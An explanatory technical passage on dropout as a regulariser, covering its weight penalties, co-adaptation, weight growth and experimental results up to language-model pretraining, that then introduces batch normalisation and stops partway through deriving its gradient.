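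*An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) tested whether the random masks alone explain dropout's benefit. Dropout boosting, which used the same masking noise, performed only about as well as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. This suggests that noise is not the whole explanation, but it does not prove that averaging accounts for the rest. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) still calls the averaging account hypothetical.

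### The penalty in linear regression

Dropout also changes which weights have the lowest training loss. For linear regression with dropout on the inputs, we can calculate this effect exactly. The prediction under a random mask is

$$\hat y=\sum_i \frac{r_i}{p}\,w_i x_i.$$

Each factor $r_i/p$ has mean 1 and variance $(1-p)/p$. The expected squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance, so

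$$\mathbb E\,(y-\hat y)^2=\Big(y-\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)^2+\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_i x_i^2 w_i^2.$$

Srivastava and colleagues derive the same penalty for a whole data set. It is a form of weight decay that multiplies each squared weight by the squared size of its input. If we record a length in centimetres instead of metres, the input becomes a hundred times larger and needs a weight a hundred times smaller, so the penalty stays the same. The factor $(1-p)/p$ is 0.25 for $p=0.8$, 1 for $p=0.5$ and 4 for $p=0.2$.

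Suppose $p=0.5$ and the only training example has two inputs, both 1, and a target of 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit it perfectly, but the penalty can differ greatly from one pair of weights to another.

| Weights | Prediction | Squared error | Penalty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11, −10) | 1 | 0 | 221 | 221 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 2/3 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.333 |

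With the weights (11, −10), the prediction is 22 if dropout removes the second input and −20 if it removes the first. The lowest expected loss is at (1/3, 1/3), where the derivative $-2(1-w_1-w_2)+2w_i$ is zero for both weights. Dropout therefore gives both inputs equal weight, but it also lowers the prediction from 1 to 2/3. The prediction shrinks less when many inputs carry the same information. With 100 identical inputs, each weight would be 1/101 and the prediction 0.99.

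### Co-adaptation

A unit is co-adapted if it depends on particular other units to correct its errors. In the example, the first input, with its weight of 11, overshoots the target by 10, and the second input cancels the excess. This works only while the inputs stay equal. For inputs of 1.1 and 1, the weights (11, −10) give 2.1, while (1/2, 1/2) give 1.05. Large cancelling weights can therefore fit the training data perfectly and fail on slightly different data. Dropout makes these weights produce large errors during training because it often removes one input of the pair and leaves the other.

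Hinton and colleagues proposed that this is why dropout reduces overfitting. In 2014, Srivastava and colleagues looked for the effect by training two autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, on MNIST with 256 hidden ReLU units each. Without dropout, most units on their own did not seem to detect anything meaningful, whereas with dropout they responded to strokes, edges and spots. But the two autoencoders had similar test errors, so this comparison does not show that the clearer features improve generalisation.

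Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout*, analysed networks with one hidden ReLU layer and squared error. Dropout on the hidden units adds the penalty

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j \lVert u_j\rVert^2\,\hat a_j^2,$$

where $u_j$ contains the outgoing weights of unit $j$ and $\hat a_j$ is the root mean square of its activation over the training set. For a given total contribution $\sum_j\lVert u_j\rVert\hat a_j$, this penalty is smallest when all units contribute equally. Arora and colleagues call a network co-adapted when a few units dominate it. When they trained networks to tell the digits 4 and 7 apart in 2020, higher dropout rates made the contributions more equal.

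However, the measure ignores signs, so the cancelling weights (11, −10) would score 0.999 on a scale where 1 means equal contributions. The experiment therefore shows that dropout spreads the work over more units, but not that it prevents units from cancelling each other's errors.

Helmbold and Long prove that dropout can even create a kind of co-adaptation. For example, a network could have two inputs of 1, a target of 1 and two hidden ReLU units with incoming weights (1, 0) and (−1, 1). With $p=0.5$, dropout doubles every input it keeps. The hidden units output 2 and 0 if both inputs are present, 2 and 0 if only the first is, and 0 and 2 if only the second is. Their sum is 2 in all three cases because the negative weight keeps the second unit at 0 whenever the first input is present. With the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum would be 4 when both inputs are present and 2 when one is missing.

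For wide enough networks with two inputs, or with more than 18, they show that every optimum under dropout has at least one negative weight on data of this kind, even though the correct output only rises with the inputs. In 2016 they also trained 1,000 pairs of networks with five inputs, one network in each pair with dropout and one without. The dropout network had more negative weights in 584 pairs and fewer in 338. Dropout therefore discourages combinations of units that fail when one unit is missing, but it can encourage units to compensate for one another.

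### When dropout stops weight growth

Without dropout, a linear classifier trained with logistic loss on separable data has weights that grow forever. Dropout on the inputs stops this growth on some data sets but not on others. Take two examples of the same class with inputs (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and give both inputs the same weight $w$. Any positive $w$ classifies both examples correctly. But if dropout removes the larger input, only the −1 remains, and the classifier gets the example wrong. For $p=0.5$, the expected loss on either example is

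$$\tfrac14\Big[\log(1+e^{-2w})+\log(1+e^{-4w})+\log(1+e^{2w})+\log 2\Big].$$

The third term comes from the mask that causes the error, and it rises with $w$. Growth stops at the minimum, which is at about $w=0.38$.

If the inputs are (1, 1) instead, every mask that keeps at least one input gives the right answer. The expected loss then falls towards $\tfrac14\log 2=0.173$ without reaching it, and the weights grow without limit despite dropout.

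Helmbold and Long (2014) prove in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* that a linear classifier trained with dropout on a finite set of examples has a unique finite optimum exactly when each input, used alone, would misclassify some example whether its weight was positive or negative. In that case, no set of separating weights classifies every example correctly under every mask. Otherwise, some direction gives the correct class under every mask that leaves a nonzero output, and the weights can grow in that direction without limit.

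The proof relies on masks that keep a single input. With 1,000 inputs and $p=0.5$, each such mask has a probability of about $10^{-301}$, so training would never draw one. Less extreme masks may stop the weight growth much earlier, but the theorem gives no figure for how large the weights can become.

The output layer of a deep network is a linear classifier of the last hidden layer's activations, so the same reasoning applies there if the lower layers stay fixed. In a two-class network, a hidden ReLU unit that is active only for examples of one class never points to the wrong class, so its outgoing weight can keep growing under dropout.

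In the linear case, Helmbold and Long also calculate the exact dropout penalty, which is the expected loss with dropout minus the loss without it. If a single weight goes to infinity while the others are zero, the penalty never exceeds $(1-p)\log 2$, or about 0.35 for $p=0.5$. If two weights grow together, the penalty goes to infinity when their contributions have opposite signs on some example, but stays bounded when the contributions always have the same sign. Arora and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks, too, a small dropout penalty is compatible with weights of any size.

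### The max-norm constraint

Hinton and colleagues combined dropout with an upper limit $c$ on the norm of the weights entering each hidden unit. If an update takes the norm above the limit, the training program rescales the weights:

$$w\leftarrow \frac{c}{\lVert w\rVert}\,w\qquad\text{if } \lVert w\rVert>c.$$

In the MNIST experiments, the squared norm of each unit's incoming weights was limited to 15, so the maximum norm $c$ was about 3.9. If an update left a unit with a norm of 5, all its incoming weights would then be reduced by 23 per cent.

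Hinton and colleagues added this limit on the weights so they could start with a very large learning rate. On MNIST the rate began at 10 and fell by 0.2 per cent per epoch, to about 0.025 after 3,000 epochs. Large early steps let training search more of the space of possible weights, but they can also make the weights explode. Weight decay pulls weights back only gradually, whereas the limit holds however large the update is. When they used dropout to fine-tune networks already trained in another way, they chose a small learning rate and left the limit out.

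The constraint also limits the weight growth that dropout allows, although in this form it does not limit the weights into the output units. Srivastava and colleagues found that the constraint typically helps even without dropout, so a gain from using both methods together is not due to dropout alone.

### How dropout differs from weight decay

In linear regression, dropout is equivalent to weight decay after rescaling the inputs. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, studied what changes in logistic regression. They approximate the dropout penalty by

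$$\frac12\,\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_n q_n(1-q_n)\sum_j x_{nj}^2\,w_j^2,$$

where $q_n$ is the predicted probability for example $n$. The factor $q_n(1-q_n)$ is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and 0.01 when the probability is 0.99, so confident predictions reduce the penalty. An input that is usually zero also costs little, because it adds to the penalty only on the examples where it appears. In document classification, for instance, a rare word can be strong evidence of the topic, and dropout allows it a large weight.

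Wager and colleagues tested this in 2013 on simulated data with 1,000 uninformative inputs and 50 informative ones that were each active 4 per cent of the time. With 75 training examples, dropout correctly classified 73 per cent of the test examples that had an active informative input, and weight decay 66 per cent. Over all test examples, dropout classified 55 per cent correctly and weight decay 53 per cent.

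The approximation is inaccurate for large weights. For a single input of 1 with a weight of 10 and $p=0.5$, it gives a penalty of 0.002, while the exact value is 0.35. Dropout therefore continues to penalise confident predictions, although the formula suggests that it stops.

Dropout can also do worse than weight decay. In 2014 Helmbold and Long constructed a data set with three kinds of example from the same class, with inputs (10, −1), (1.1, −1) and (−1, 1.1). Equal positive weights classify them all correctly, and mild weight decay finds a perfect classifier. Dropout with a rate of one third or more produces a classifier that misclassifies at least a third of the data. When dropout removes the first input, two of the three kinds of example push the weight on the second input to be negative, and a negative weight there causes (−1, 1.1) to be misclassified. Helmbold and Long also constructed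 a data set on which weight decay does worse, because it heavily penalises the large weight needed on one small but nearly perfect input, while dropout allows it.

Dropout and weight decay differ further in deep ReLU networks. A weight-decay penalty depends only on the weights and is never negative, but Helmbold and Long's 2016 analysis, which uses squared error, shows that the dropout penalty can depend on the labels and can be negative. In their example, a network with inputs 1 and −1 outputs 0 without dropout. If the target is 8, the squared error is 64 without dropout and 54 on average with it, so the penalty is −10. If the target is 0, the penalty is +6.

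Dropout also doesn't balance the weights between layers. Scaling one layer of a ReLU network up and the next down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged under any dropout mask. One layer's norm can therefore grow while another's shrinks without changing the loss, whereas weight decay penalises a large imbalance.

Depth also affects the dropout and weight-decay penalties differently. Helmbold and Long describe networks in which all the weights are equal and the output can grow with each layer even though the weights stay small. If the output doubles with each added layer, their lower bound on the dropout penalty quadruples each time, while the weight-decay penalty grows only about linearly with depth. The dropout penalty grows with the output, so it can be large in a deep network even when every weight is small.

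*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) fitted a single weight-decay strength to the training of networks with dropout. The fitted strength rose with the dropout rate in narrower networks, but the relationship varied between architectures, and a single strength did not fully describe the effect of dropout.

### Correlated units and label noise

Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, calculated how dropout affects a network throughout training. A fixed "teacher" network with $M$ hidden units labels random inputs, and noise with variance $\sigma^2$ corrupts the labels. A "student" network with $K$ hidden units learns from these examples by stochastic gradient descent on the squared error. Both networks have one hidden layer with a sigmoid-shaped activation function, and their output weights are fixed at 1. When the inputs have very many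 dimensions, differential equations describe the student's progress, and their predictions closely matched simulations.

With one teacher unit and two student units, the weights of each student unit can be split into a useful part and a noisy part:

$$w_i=R_i\,w^*+\tilde w_i,$$

where $w^*$ is the teacher's weight vector and $\tilde w_i$ is perpendicular to it. Without dropout, both units learn from the same examples at every step and pick up similar noise. With dropout, they train together on only a share $p^2$ of the examples, although each trains on a share $p$. Early in training, if the weights start at zero, the correlation between the two noisy parts therefore equals $p$.

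Lower correlation helps because the network adds the units' outputs, and independent errors partly cancel. If two noisy parts have equal variance, their average has the same variance as each part when their correlation is 1, and three quarters of it when their correlation is 0.5. But dropout also gives each unit fewer updates, and the unit aligns less closely with the teacher. In Mori and Mignacco's main example, with $p=0.68$, the reduced correlation outweighed the weaker alignment, and dropout lowered the error on new examples.

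The best balance depends on the label noise. Early in training, their result for the best retention probability is equivalent to solving

$$\eta\Big(\frac M3+\sigma^2\Big)\big(4p^2+3(K-1)p\big)=2M,$$

with $p$ set to 1 if the solution is larger. More noise, a higher learning rate $\eta$ or more student units all lower the best $p$. For two student units, one teacher unit and a learning rate of 1, the formula gives the following values.

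| Variance of the label noise | Best retention probability | Best dropout rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.34 | 66% |

Later in training, too, the best dropout rate generally rose with label noise. But if we also choose the best learning rate for the early phase, the best $p$ is 1. Part of the benefit in this model therefore comes from correcting a learning rate that is too high, although a lower learning rate also slows learning.

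Strong dropout can also stop the student's units from specialising in different teacher units. At first, each student unit aligns equally with all the teacher units, and the error levels off. Without dropout, the student units later specialise. In the case Mori and Mignacco analysed, with equal numbers of student and teacher units and a small learning rate, the student units do not specialise if $p$ is below a critical value. When labels are accurate, little or no dropout is best. With very noisy labels, a student with $p=0.7$ that never specialised still had a lower error than one with $p=0.96$ that did. At intermediate noise, the best $p$ depends on how long training lasts. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025) extends the theory to dropout rates that change during training.

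The student in this model trains on a new example at every step, so it has no fixed training set to memorise. The theory explains how dropout reduces the damage from noisy labels, but it does not cover overfitting from repeated training on the same examples.

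## What experiments show about dropout

Most experiments on dropout train the network on the same examples many times, a case that Mori and Mignacco's theory does not cover. In the first experiments, from 2012 and 2014, dropout lowered the test error on images, speech and text, but by very different amounts. Later experiments showed that the benefit depends on the amount of training data relative to the size of the network, and that dropout usually harms language models that see each example only once.

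### Results from 2012 and 2014

On MNIST, the best published result for a standard feed-forward network had been 160 errors on the 10,000 test images. In 2012 Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 130 by dropping half of the hidden units, and to about 110 by also dropping 20 per cent of the pixels. They tried four designs, with two or three hidden layers of 800 to 2,000 units each.

The table also lists their results on other data and the 2014 results of Srivastava and colleagues. TIMIT contains recorded speech, and Reuters contains news articles to be sorted into 50 topics.

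| Data set | Training examples | Error without dropout | Error with dropout | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (2012) | 60,000 | 1.60% | 1.10% | 31% |
| TIMIT (2012) | 1.1 million | 22.7% | 19.7% | 13% |
| ImageNet (2012) | about 1 million | 48.6% | 42.4% | 13% |
| Reuters (2012) | 201,369 | 31.05% | 29.62% | 5% |
| SVHN (2014) | about 600,000 | 3.95% | 2.55% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 (2014) | 50,000 | 14.98% | 12.61% | 16% |
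| CIFAR-100 (2014) | 50,000 | 43.48% | 37.20% | 14% |

The table's MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures without dropout are other researchers' published results, and their networks also differed from the dropout networks in other ways. On ImageNet, Hinton and colleagues used the same network with and without dropout, and dropped half of the units in a single layer. But they had chosen its architecture because it did best with dropout on validation data. A smaller network might have done better than 48.6 per cent without dropout, so the table probably overstates the gain somewhat.

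The fairest comparison from 2012 used five networks pretrained on unlabelled MNIST images. They made 88 to 103 errors after fine-tuning with ordinary backpropagation and 77 to 83 after fine-tuning with dropout. The dropout runs used neither weight decay nor a max-norm constraint, so a limit on the weights cannot explain their lower error.

In convolutional networks, the benefit of dropout depended on which layers used it. On CIFAR-100 in 2014, dropout in the fully connected layers alone lowered the error from 43.48 to 41.26 per cent, and adding it to the convolutional layers lowered the error further to 37.20 per cent. Dropout helped in the convolutional layers even though they have few weights and might be expected to need little protection from overfitting. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that it helps there by feeding noisy inputs to the fully connected layers above.

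Dropout also made very large networks usable. In 2014 a network with two hidden layers of 8,192 units each, and more than 65 million weights, reached an error of 0.95 per cent on MNIST with dropout and a max-norm constraint. Networks with three layers of this width did slightly worse at the same dropout rate. Stronger dropout improved them, but they still did worse than the two-layer network.

### Separating dropout from limits on the weights

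Many of the best results combined dropout with a max-norm constraint, which can itself lower the test error. In 2014 Srivastava and colleagues compared several regularisers on MNIST, using one ReLU network with hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024 and 2,048 units. They tuned the strength of each regulariser on validation data. Four of their test errors form a square:

| Limit on the weights | Without dropout | With dropout |
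|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1.62% | 1.25% |
| Max-norm constraint | 1.35% | 1.05% |

Adding dropout lowered the error by 0.37 points with weight decay and by 0.30 points with the max-norm constraint. Replacing weight decay with max-norm lowered it by 0.27 points without dropout and by 0.20 points with it. Between a third and a half of the 0.57-point difference between weight decay alone (1.62) and dropout plus max-norm (1.05) therefore comes from replacing weight decay, so comparing only those two results would overstate the effect of dropout.

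Differences of this size are unlikely to be due to the random seed. In 2014, a similar dropout network had an error of 1.08 per cent on MNIST over ten seeds, give or take 0.04.

The comparison has no run with dropout alone and none without any regulariser, so we cannot tell how much dropout achieves by itself or whether weight decay adds anything to it. Another comparison in the same paper lists an error of 1.25 per cent for a dropout network with no stated weight limit, the same as for dropout with weight decay. But according to the paper's appendix, all the networks in that second comparison seem to have had a max-norm constraint.

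It is also unclear why the constraint helped. The lower error could come from smaller weights or from the very high learning rates that the constraint makes safe. Srivastava and colleagues recommend learning rates 10 to 100 times higher with dropout than without. When they fine-tuned pretrained speech networks with dropout at a low learning rate, the constraint made no difference, which suggests that the learning rate matters. The MNIST comparison includes no weight norms or training errors that would help to decide between the two explanations.

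### How much dropout to use

Dropping too many units can raise the test error. In 2014 Srivastava and colleagues varied the retention probability $p$ of the hidden units in an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units, without dropping any inputs. The test error was roughly constant for $p$ between 0.4 and 0.8 and rose on either side. At low $p$ the training error was also high, so the network was underfitting because too few units were active at any time to learn the task.

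More units can make up for part of this. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with wider layers at lower values of $p$, keeping the expected number of active units the same. At $p=0.1$, this reduced the test error from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. As a rule of thumb, they recommend at least $n/p$ units for a layer that works best with $n$ units without dropout, which at $p=0.5$ means at least doubling its width. Training with dropout also took two to three times as long, which they attribute to noisier gradients.

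Random noise that does not switch units off can work as well as dropout. In 2014 Srivastava and colleagues multiplied each activation by a normally distributed random number with mean 1 and the same variance as the dropout factor, $(1-p)/p$. Averaged over ten seeds, the error on MNIST was 0.95 per cent with this noise and 1.08 per cent with ordinary dropout, and on CIFAR-10 the errors were 12.5 and 12.6 per cent. In linear regression, both kinds of noise produce the same penalty on the weights, because the penalty depends only on the noise's mean and variance. The similar error rates are harder to explain if dropout's benefit requires training subnetworks with units missing.

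### How the benefit depends on the amount of data

The number of training examples is a poor guide to how much dropout helps when the tasks and networks also differ. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the small improvement on Reuters to the dataset's size, since overfitting is not very serious with more than 200,000 articles. But SVHN has about three times as many training examples, and dropout lowered the error there by more than a third.

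In 2014, Srivastava and colleagues trained the same network architecture with and without dropout on 100 to 50,000 MNIST images. Dropout brought no improvement with 100 or 500 images. With more images, its benefit grew and then shrank. Their explanation is that a large network can memorise a very small training set despite the noise dropout adds, while a large training set leaves little overfitting to prevent.

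Dropout can help even when the data set is small. On a genetics task with 2,932 training examples in 2014, a dropout network scored 567 bits on a measure of the quality of its predicted probabilities, compared with 440 for a network with early stopping. A Bayesian neural network, which gives more weight to models that explain the data well, scored 623. Dropout approximates an average in which all subnetworks count equally, so it needed less computation than the Bayesian network but was less accurate.

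*Regularization Effect of Dropout* (Zhao, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, repeated the data-size experiment on MNIST. The original description left out several settings, including the learning rate and the number of epochs, so Zhao had to choose them. Dropout again gave a clear benefit only at intermediate data sizes. Finding the same pattern with different settings makes it more believable.

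In 2021 Zhao also trained networks on artificial data with ten inputs, only one of which carried information about the class. Zhao measured how much a trained network relied on the nine useless inputs by removing the useful one and checking how well the network still classified its training examples. Dropout reduced this reliance when there was plenty of data, but when there was little, dropout increased the reliance and so made the network overfit more.

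The experiment's design may have contributed to this result. Zhao dropped half the inputs as well as half the hidden units, so the only useful input was missing half the time. In those steps, the network could lower its loss only by fitting accidental patterns in the other nine inputs. A small training set contains many such patterns. On MNIST, where hundreds of pixels carry overlapping information, dropping some pixels does much less harm.

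Wider networks needed more data before dropout helped. On the same artificial task, dropout began to improve networks with 10 units per hidden layer at about 100 examples, but networks with 1,000 units per layer needed at least 1,000 examples. The wider networks also overfitted more without dropout.

Zhao's measurements also connect dropout to weight growth. Without dropout, the norm of the trained weights first rose with the number of examples and then fell, and dropout changed it most near the peak. This rise and fall roughly matches the theory of weight growth, in which more examples leave a smaller margin between overlapping classes until the network can no longer fit every example. Dropout improved accuracy mostly where the norm would otherwise have been high. This is a correlation, and Zhao found the same pattern in two other measures of complexity.

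### Smaller activations in an autoencoder

In 2014 Srivastava and colleagues also measured the activations in their two MNIST autoencoders. The average activation was about 2.0 in the one trained without dropout and 0.7 in the one trained with it, which also had many more activations close to zero.

The drop from 2.0 to 0.7 is not evidence that dropout prevents saturation. The hidden units were ReLUs, which do not saturate above zero, so the drop does not change how much gradient passes through them. If anything, the dropout network probably had more units on the flat part below zero for any given image, though these units may be active for other images.

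The lower average does not imply smaller weights either, because rescaling two neighbouring layers can shrink the activations without changing the output. To test whether dropout reduces saturation, one would have to train sigmoid or tanh networks with and without dropout and compare the slopes of their units.

### Dropout only at the start of training

Since 2014, training sets have grown and dropout rates have fallen. The first experiments dropped half of the hidden units, but a rate of 0.1 later became common, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*. When they varied the rate on ImageNet, the best value fell as they added data or made the model smaller, and was sometimes zero.

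"Dropout Reduces Underfitting" (2023) reports experiments on networks too small to overfit ImageNet. One was its smallest vision transformer, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Dropout throughout training made this network much less accurate, but dropout in only the early epochs made it slightly more accurate.

| Dropout | Accuracy | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
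| None | 73.9% | 3.443 |
| Throughout, at a rate of 0.1 | 67.9% | 3.885 |
| Early epochs only | 74.3% | 3.394 |

The 0.4-point gain is small, but it is an average over three runs with a typical standard deviation of 0.14 points, and two other small architectures improved by 0.3 and 0.4 points. The lower training loss means early dropout helped the network fit its training data, whereas a regulariser usually makes the fit worse. Early dropout did not improve a larger transformer that already benefited from ordinary dropout.

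Liu and colleagues explain the improvement by the direction of the gradients. For about the first 1,000 steps, the mini-batch gradients were smaller with dropout, but their directions were more alike and closer to that of the gradient over the whole training set. The weights therefore moved further from their starting values, despite the smaller gradients. Later in training, dropout made the mini-batch gradients match the direction of the whole-set gradient less closely.

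If this explanation is right, early dropout should help less with larger mini-batches, whose gradients are already more accurate. Its benefit did largely disappear when Liu and colleagues doubled the batch size from 4,096 to 8,192 images.

Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024), in *STLM Engineering Report*, studied language models with fewer than 100 million parameters. They found that dropout still reduced overfitting and might also improve the fit when data were plentiful, but that the explanation based on gradient directions did not apply to these models.

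### Language models that see their data once

Large language models usually learn from a single pass over a huge collection of text. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested dropout under these conditions. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and Pythia, which predicts the next word, at 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

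The models trained without dropout had a lower loss on held-out text. They also did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.3 hurt performance more than 0.15 did. Models trained with dropout for only the first 35 per cent of training also did worse than those trained without it.

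That last result is hard to reconcile with the gradient explanation from 2023. The larger Pythia model trained on only four text sequences per step, so its gradients must have been noisy, and early dropout should have been able to help a lot. Text may differ from images here, or 35 per cent of training may have been too long to keep dropout on, although in the 2023 experiments dropout still helped when it was kept on for up to half of training.

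The harm from dropout throughout training is consistent with the data-size experiment, where the benefit of dropout had begun to shrink on large MNIST training sets. A single pass over a huge collection is an extreme case of this. Every mini-batch is new to the network, so the loss on it before the update also estimates the loss on unseen text, and dropout has hardly any generalisation gap to close. Dropout still makes the gradients noisier and lets only part of the network learn from each example. When Liu, Bauer and Manning later trained BERT for two or three passes on much smaller sets of questions and sentence pairs, they switched dropout on for all the models.

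### Language models that repeat their data

Overfitting returns when text is scarce and a model is trained on it many times. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a 600-million-parameter model for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). With a standard weight decay of 0.1 and no dropout, the validation loss began to rise after about 28 passes, and scores on benchmark tasks began to fall after about 84.

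Gao and colleagues then tried dropout and stronger weight decay separately. The second column of results leaves out LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

| Regulariser | Average accuracy on six tasks | Average without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 46.8% | 47.4% |
| Weight decay of 0.5 | 49.9% | 49.8% |
| Weight decay of 0.1 and dropout at a rate of 0.1 | 51.3% | 50.2% |

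Dropout and strong weight decay both helped. Dropout did better on average, but most of its lead came from LAMBADA, and the two were nearly level on the other five tasks. The plain model's scores had been falling late in training, so stopping it earlier might have narrowed the gap.

The dropout in the table applied to the small feed-forward networks inside each transformer block. A rate of 0.3 also worked well there, but 0.5 was too high. Dropout in the attention layers, which combine information from different words, stopped the validation loss from rising but hardly improved the benchmark scores. So a validation loss that no longer rises is weak evidence that a regulariser has made the model more capable.

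Other groups have trained on even less text and relied on much stronger weight decay. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on repeated passes over 200 million tokens. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million at a weight decay of 0.1, even after they tuned the number of passes. When they used weight decay of up to 3.2, the loss fell with every increase in model size.

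Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that the best weight decay depends on the amount of data in the way the dropout experiments would suggest. The table gives the values they selected for three model sizes.

| Different tokens | 72 million parameters | 257 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
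| 200 million | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 300 million | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 400 million | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Within each column, the learning rate was the same and the best weight decay fell to a quarter as the data quadrupled. The two larger models shared a learning rate, and the largest needed the strongest decay. The smallest model's values, in the first column, cannot be compared directly with the others because the optimiser multiplies the decay by the learning rate, which was ten times higher for that model.

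Xu and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1 throughout, so they did not measure the effect of dropout itself, but their results suggest that such mild dropout may be too weak when data are very scarce. With this dropout and a weight decay of 0.1, their model with 257 million parameters reached a validation loss of 3.88. Tuning the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together lowered it to 3.42. Dropout at the same rate had worked well with standard weight decay in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the model had 5 distinct tokens per parameter, compared with about 0.4 in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments differ in other ways too.

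Random removal can still help when weight decay is strong. In 2026, Xu and colleagues added a second loss for predicting the next token after hiding up to half of the input tokens, which resembles dropout on the inputs. This lowered the validation loss at all five model sizes and with each of five random seeds. The reduction grew from 0.006 for the smallest model to about 0.03 for the two largest, which had the most parameters per token and so the most room to overfit. They estimate that, for very large models, the method improves results as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text would, but it requires a second forward pass for every batch.

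Averaging separately trained models, which dropout is supposed to imitate with less computation, also helped when weight decay was already strong. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, three averaged models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than their estimate for a single model of unlimited size. For large ensembles, the best members were trained with less weight decay and more passes over the data than the best single model, so each was more overfitted on its own. This supports the idea that averaging cancels part of the overfitting, but these models were trained independently, whereas dropout's subnetworks share weights.

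## How batch normalisation keeps activations in range

Batch normalisation directly controls the size of pre-activations, whereas dropout changes which units take part in a training step without limiting that size. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the method to speed up training and to make deep networks with saturating activation functions easier to train.

### The algorithm

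Let $z_1,\dots,z_m$ be one unit's pre-activations on the $m$ examples of a mini-batch. Batch normalisation first computes their mean and variance:

$$\mu=\frac1m\sum_i z_i,\qquad v=\frac1m\sum_i (z_i-\mu)^2.$$

It then normalises each pre-activation and applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$:

$$\hat z_i=\frac{z_i-\mu}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}},\qquad y_i=\gamma\,\hat z_i+\beta.$$

The activation function receives $y_i$ instead of $z_i$. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each unit has its own $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which gradient descent adjusts along with the weights. The unit's original bias is redundant, because subtracting the mean cancels it and $\beta$ takes its place.

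Without $\gamma$ and $\beta$, normalisation would restrict what the network can compute. The inputs to a sigmoid unit, for example, would mostly fall on the nearly straight middle part of its curve. Setting $\gamma=\sqrt v$ and $\beta=\mu$ restores the original pre-activations, so the network can undo the normalisation if that lowers the loss.

In a convolutional layer, batch normalisation pools all positions in the image when it computes the mean and variance. With 32 images and 28 × 28 positions, each mean is an average of 25,088 values.

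At test time, the prediction for one image should not depend on the other images in the batch, so the network uses stored averages of the means and variances from training. Because these averages are fixed, batch normalisation becomes a fixed linear function of $z$ that can be merged into the layer's weights.

### One unit and four examples

Suppose a sigmoid unit has pre-activations of 6, 8, 10 and 12 on a mini-batch of four examples. Their mean is 9 and their variance is 5, so normalisation subtracts 9 and divides by the standard deviation, 2.236. The table also gives the result for a learned scale of $\gamma=5$, with $\beta=0$.

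| Pre-activation | Sigmoid slope | Normalised | Sigmoid slope | With $\gamma=5$ | Sigmoid slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.002 | −1.34 | 0.16 | −6.71 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | −0.45 | 0.24 | −2.24 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 2.24 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.000006 | 1.34 | 0.16 | 6.71 | 0.001 |

Before normalisation, the unit is saturated on all four examples. Normalisation raises the sigmoid's slope for the first example from 0.002 to 0.16 and brings all four slopes close to the maximum of 0.25. It limits saturation in any mini-batch because, by Chebyshev's inequality, at most 5 per cent of the normalised values can be more than 4.5 from zero, and the sigmoid's slope at 4.5 is 0.011.

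But the guarantee applies to $\hat z$, not to the value $y$ that enters the activation function. With $\gamma=5$, the unit saturates again on the first and last examples, and $\gamma=2.236$ with $\beta=9$ undoes the normalisation. The algorithm doesn't limit $\gamma$ or $\beta$, so saturation can return if gradient descent makes them large.

The guarantee also fails for unusual examples at test time, because the stored averages do not adapt to them. With a stored mean of 9 and a stored variance of 5, a test example with a pre-activation of 30 has a normalised value of 9.4, where the sigmoid is almost flat.

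### Gradients through the mean and variance

The mean and variance depend on the weights, so backpropagation has to take this into account. Ioffe and Szegedy explain why with a layer that adds a bias $b$ to its input and then subtracts the mean over the training data. Suppose that gradient descent treats the mean as a constant, the average gradient at the layer's output is −0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1. A step then raises $b$ by 0.02, but the mean also rises by 0.02, so subtracting it cancels the change.

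The output and the loss stay the same, so the next step raises $b$ by 0.02 again. If nothing else in the network changes, $b$ reaches 200 after 10,000 steps without any effect on the loss. In their early experiments, Ioffe and Szegedy saw networks blow up when they computed the normalisation outside the gradient step.

The correct gradient follows from the chain rule. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the loss changes with $y_i$, and let a bar denote an average over the mini-batch. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the gradient for the pre-activation is

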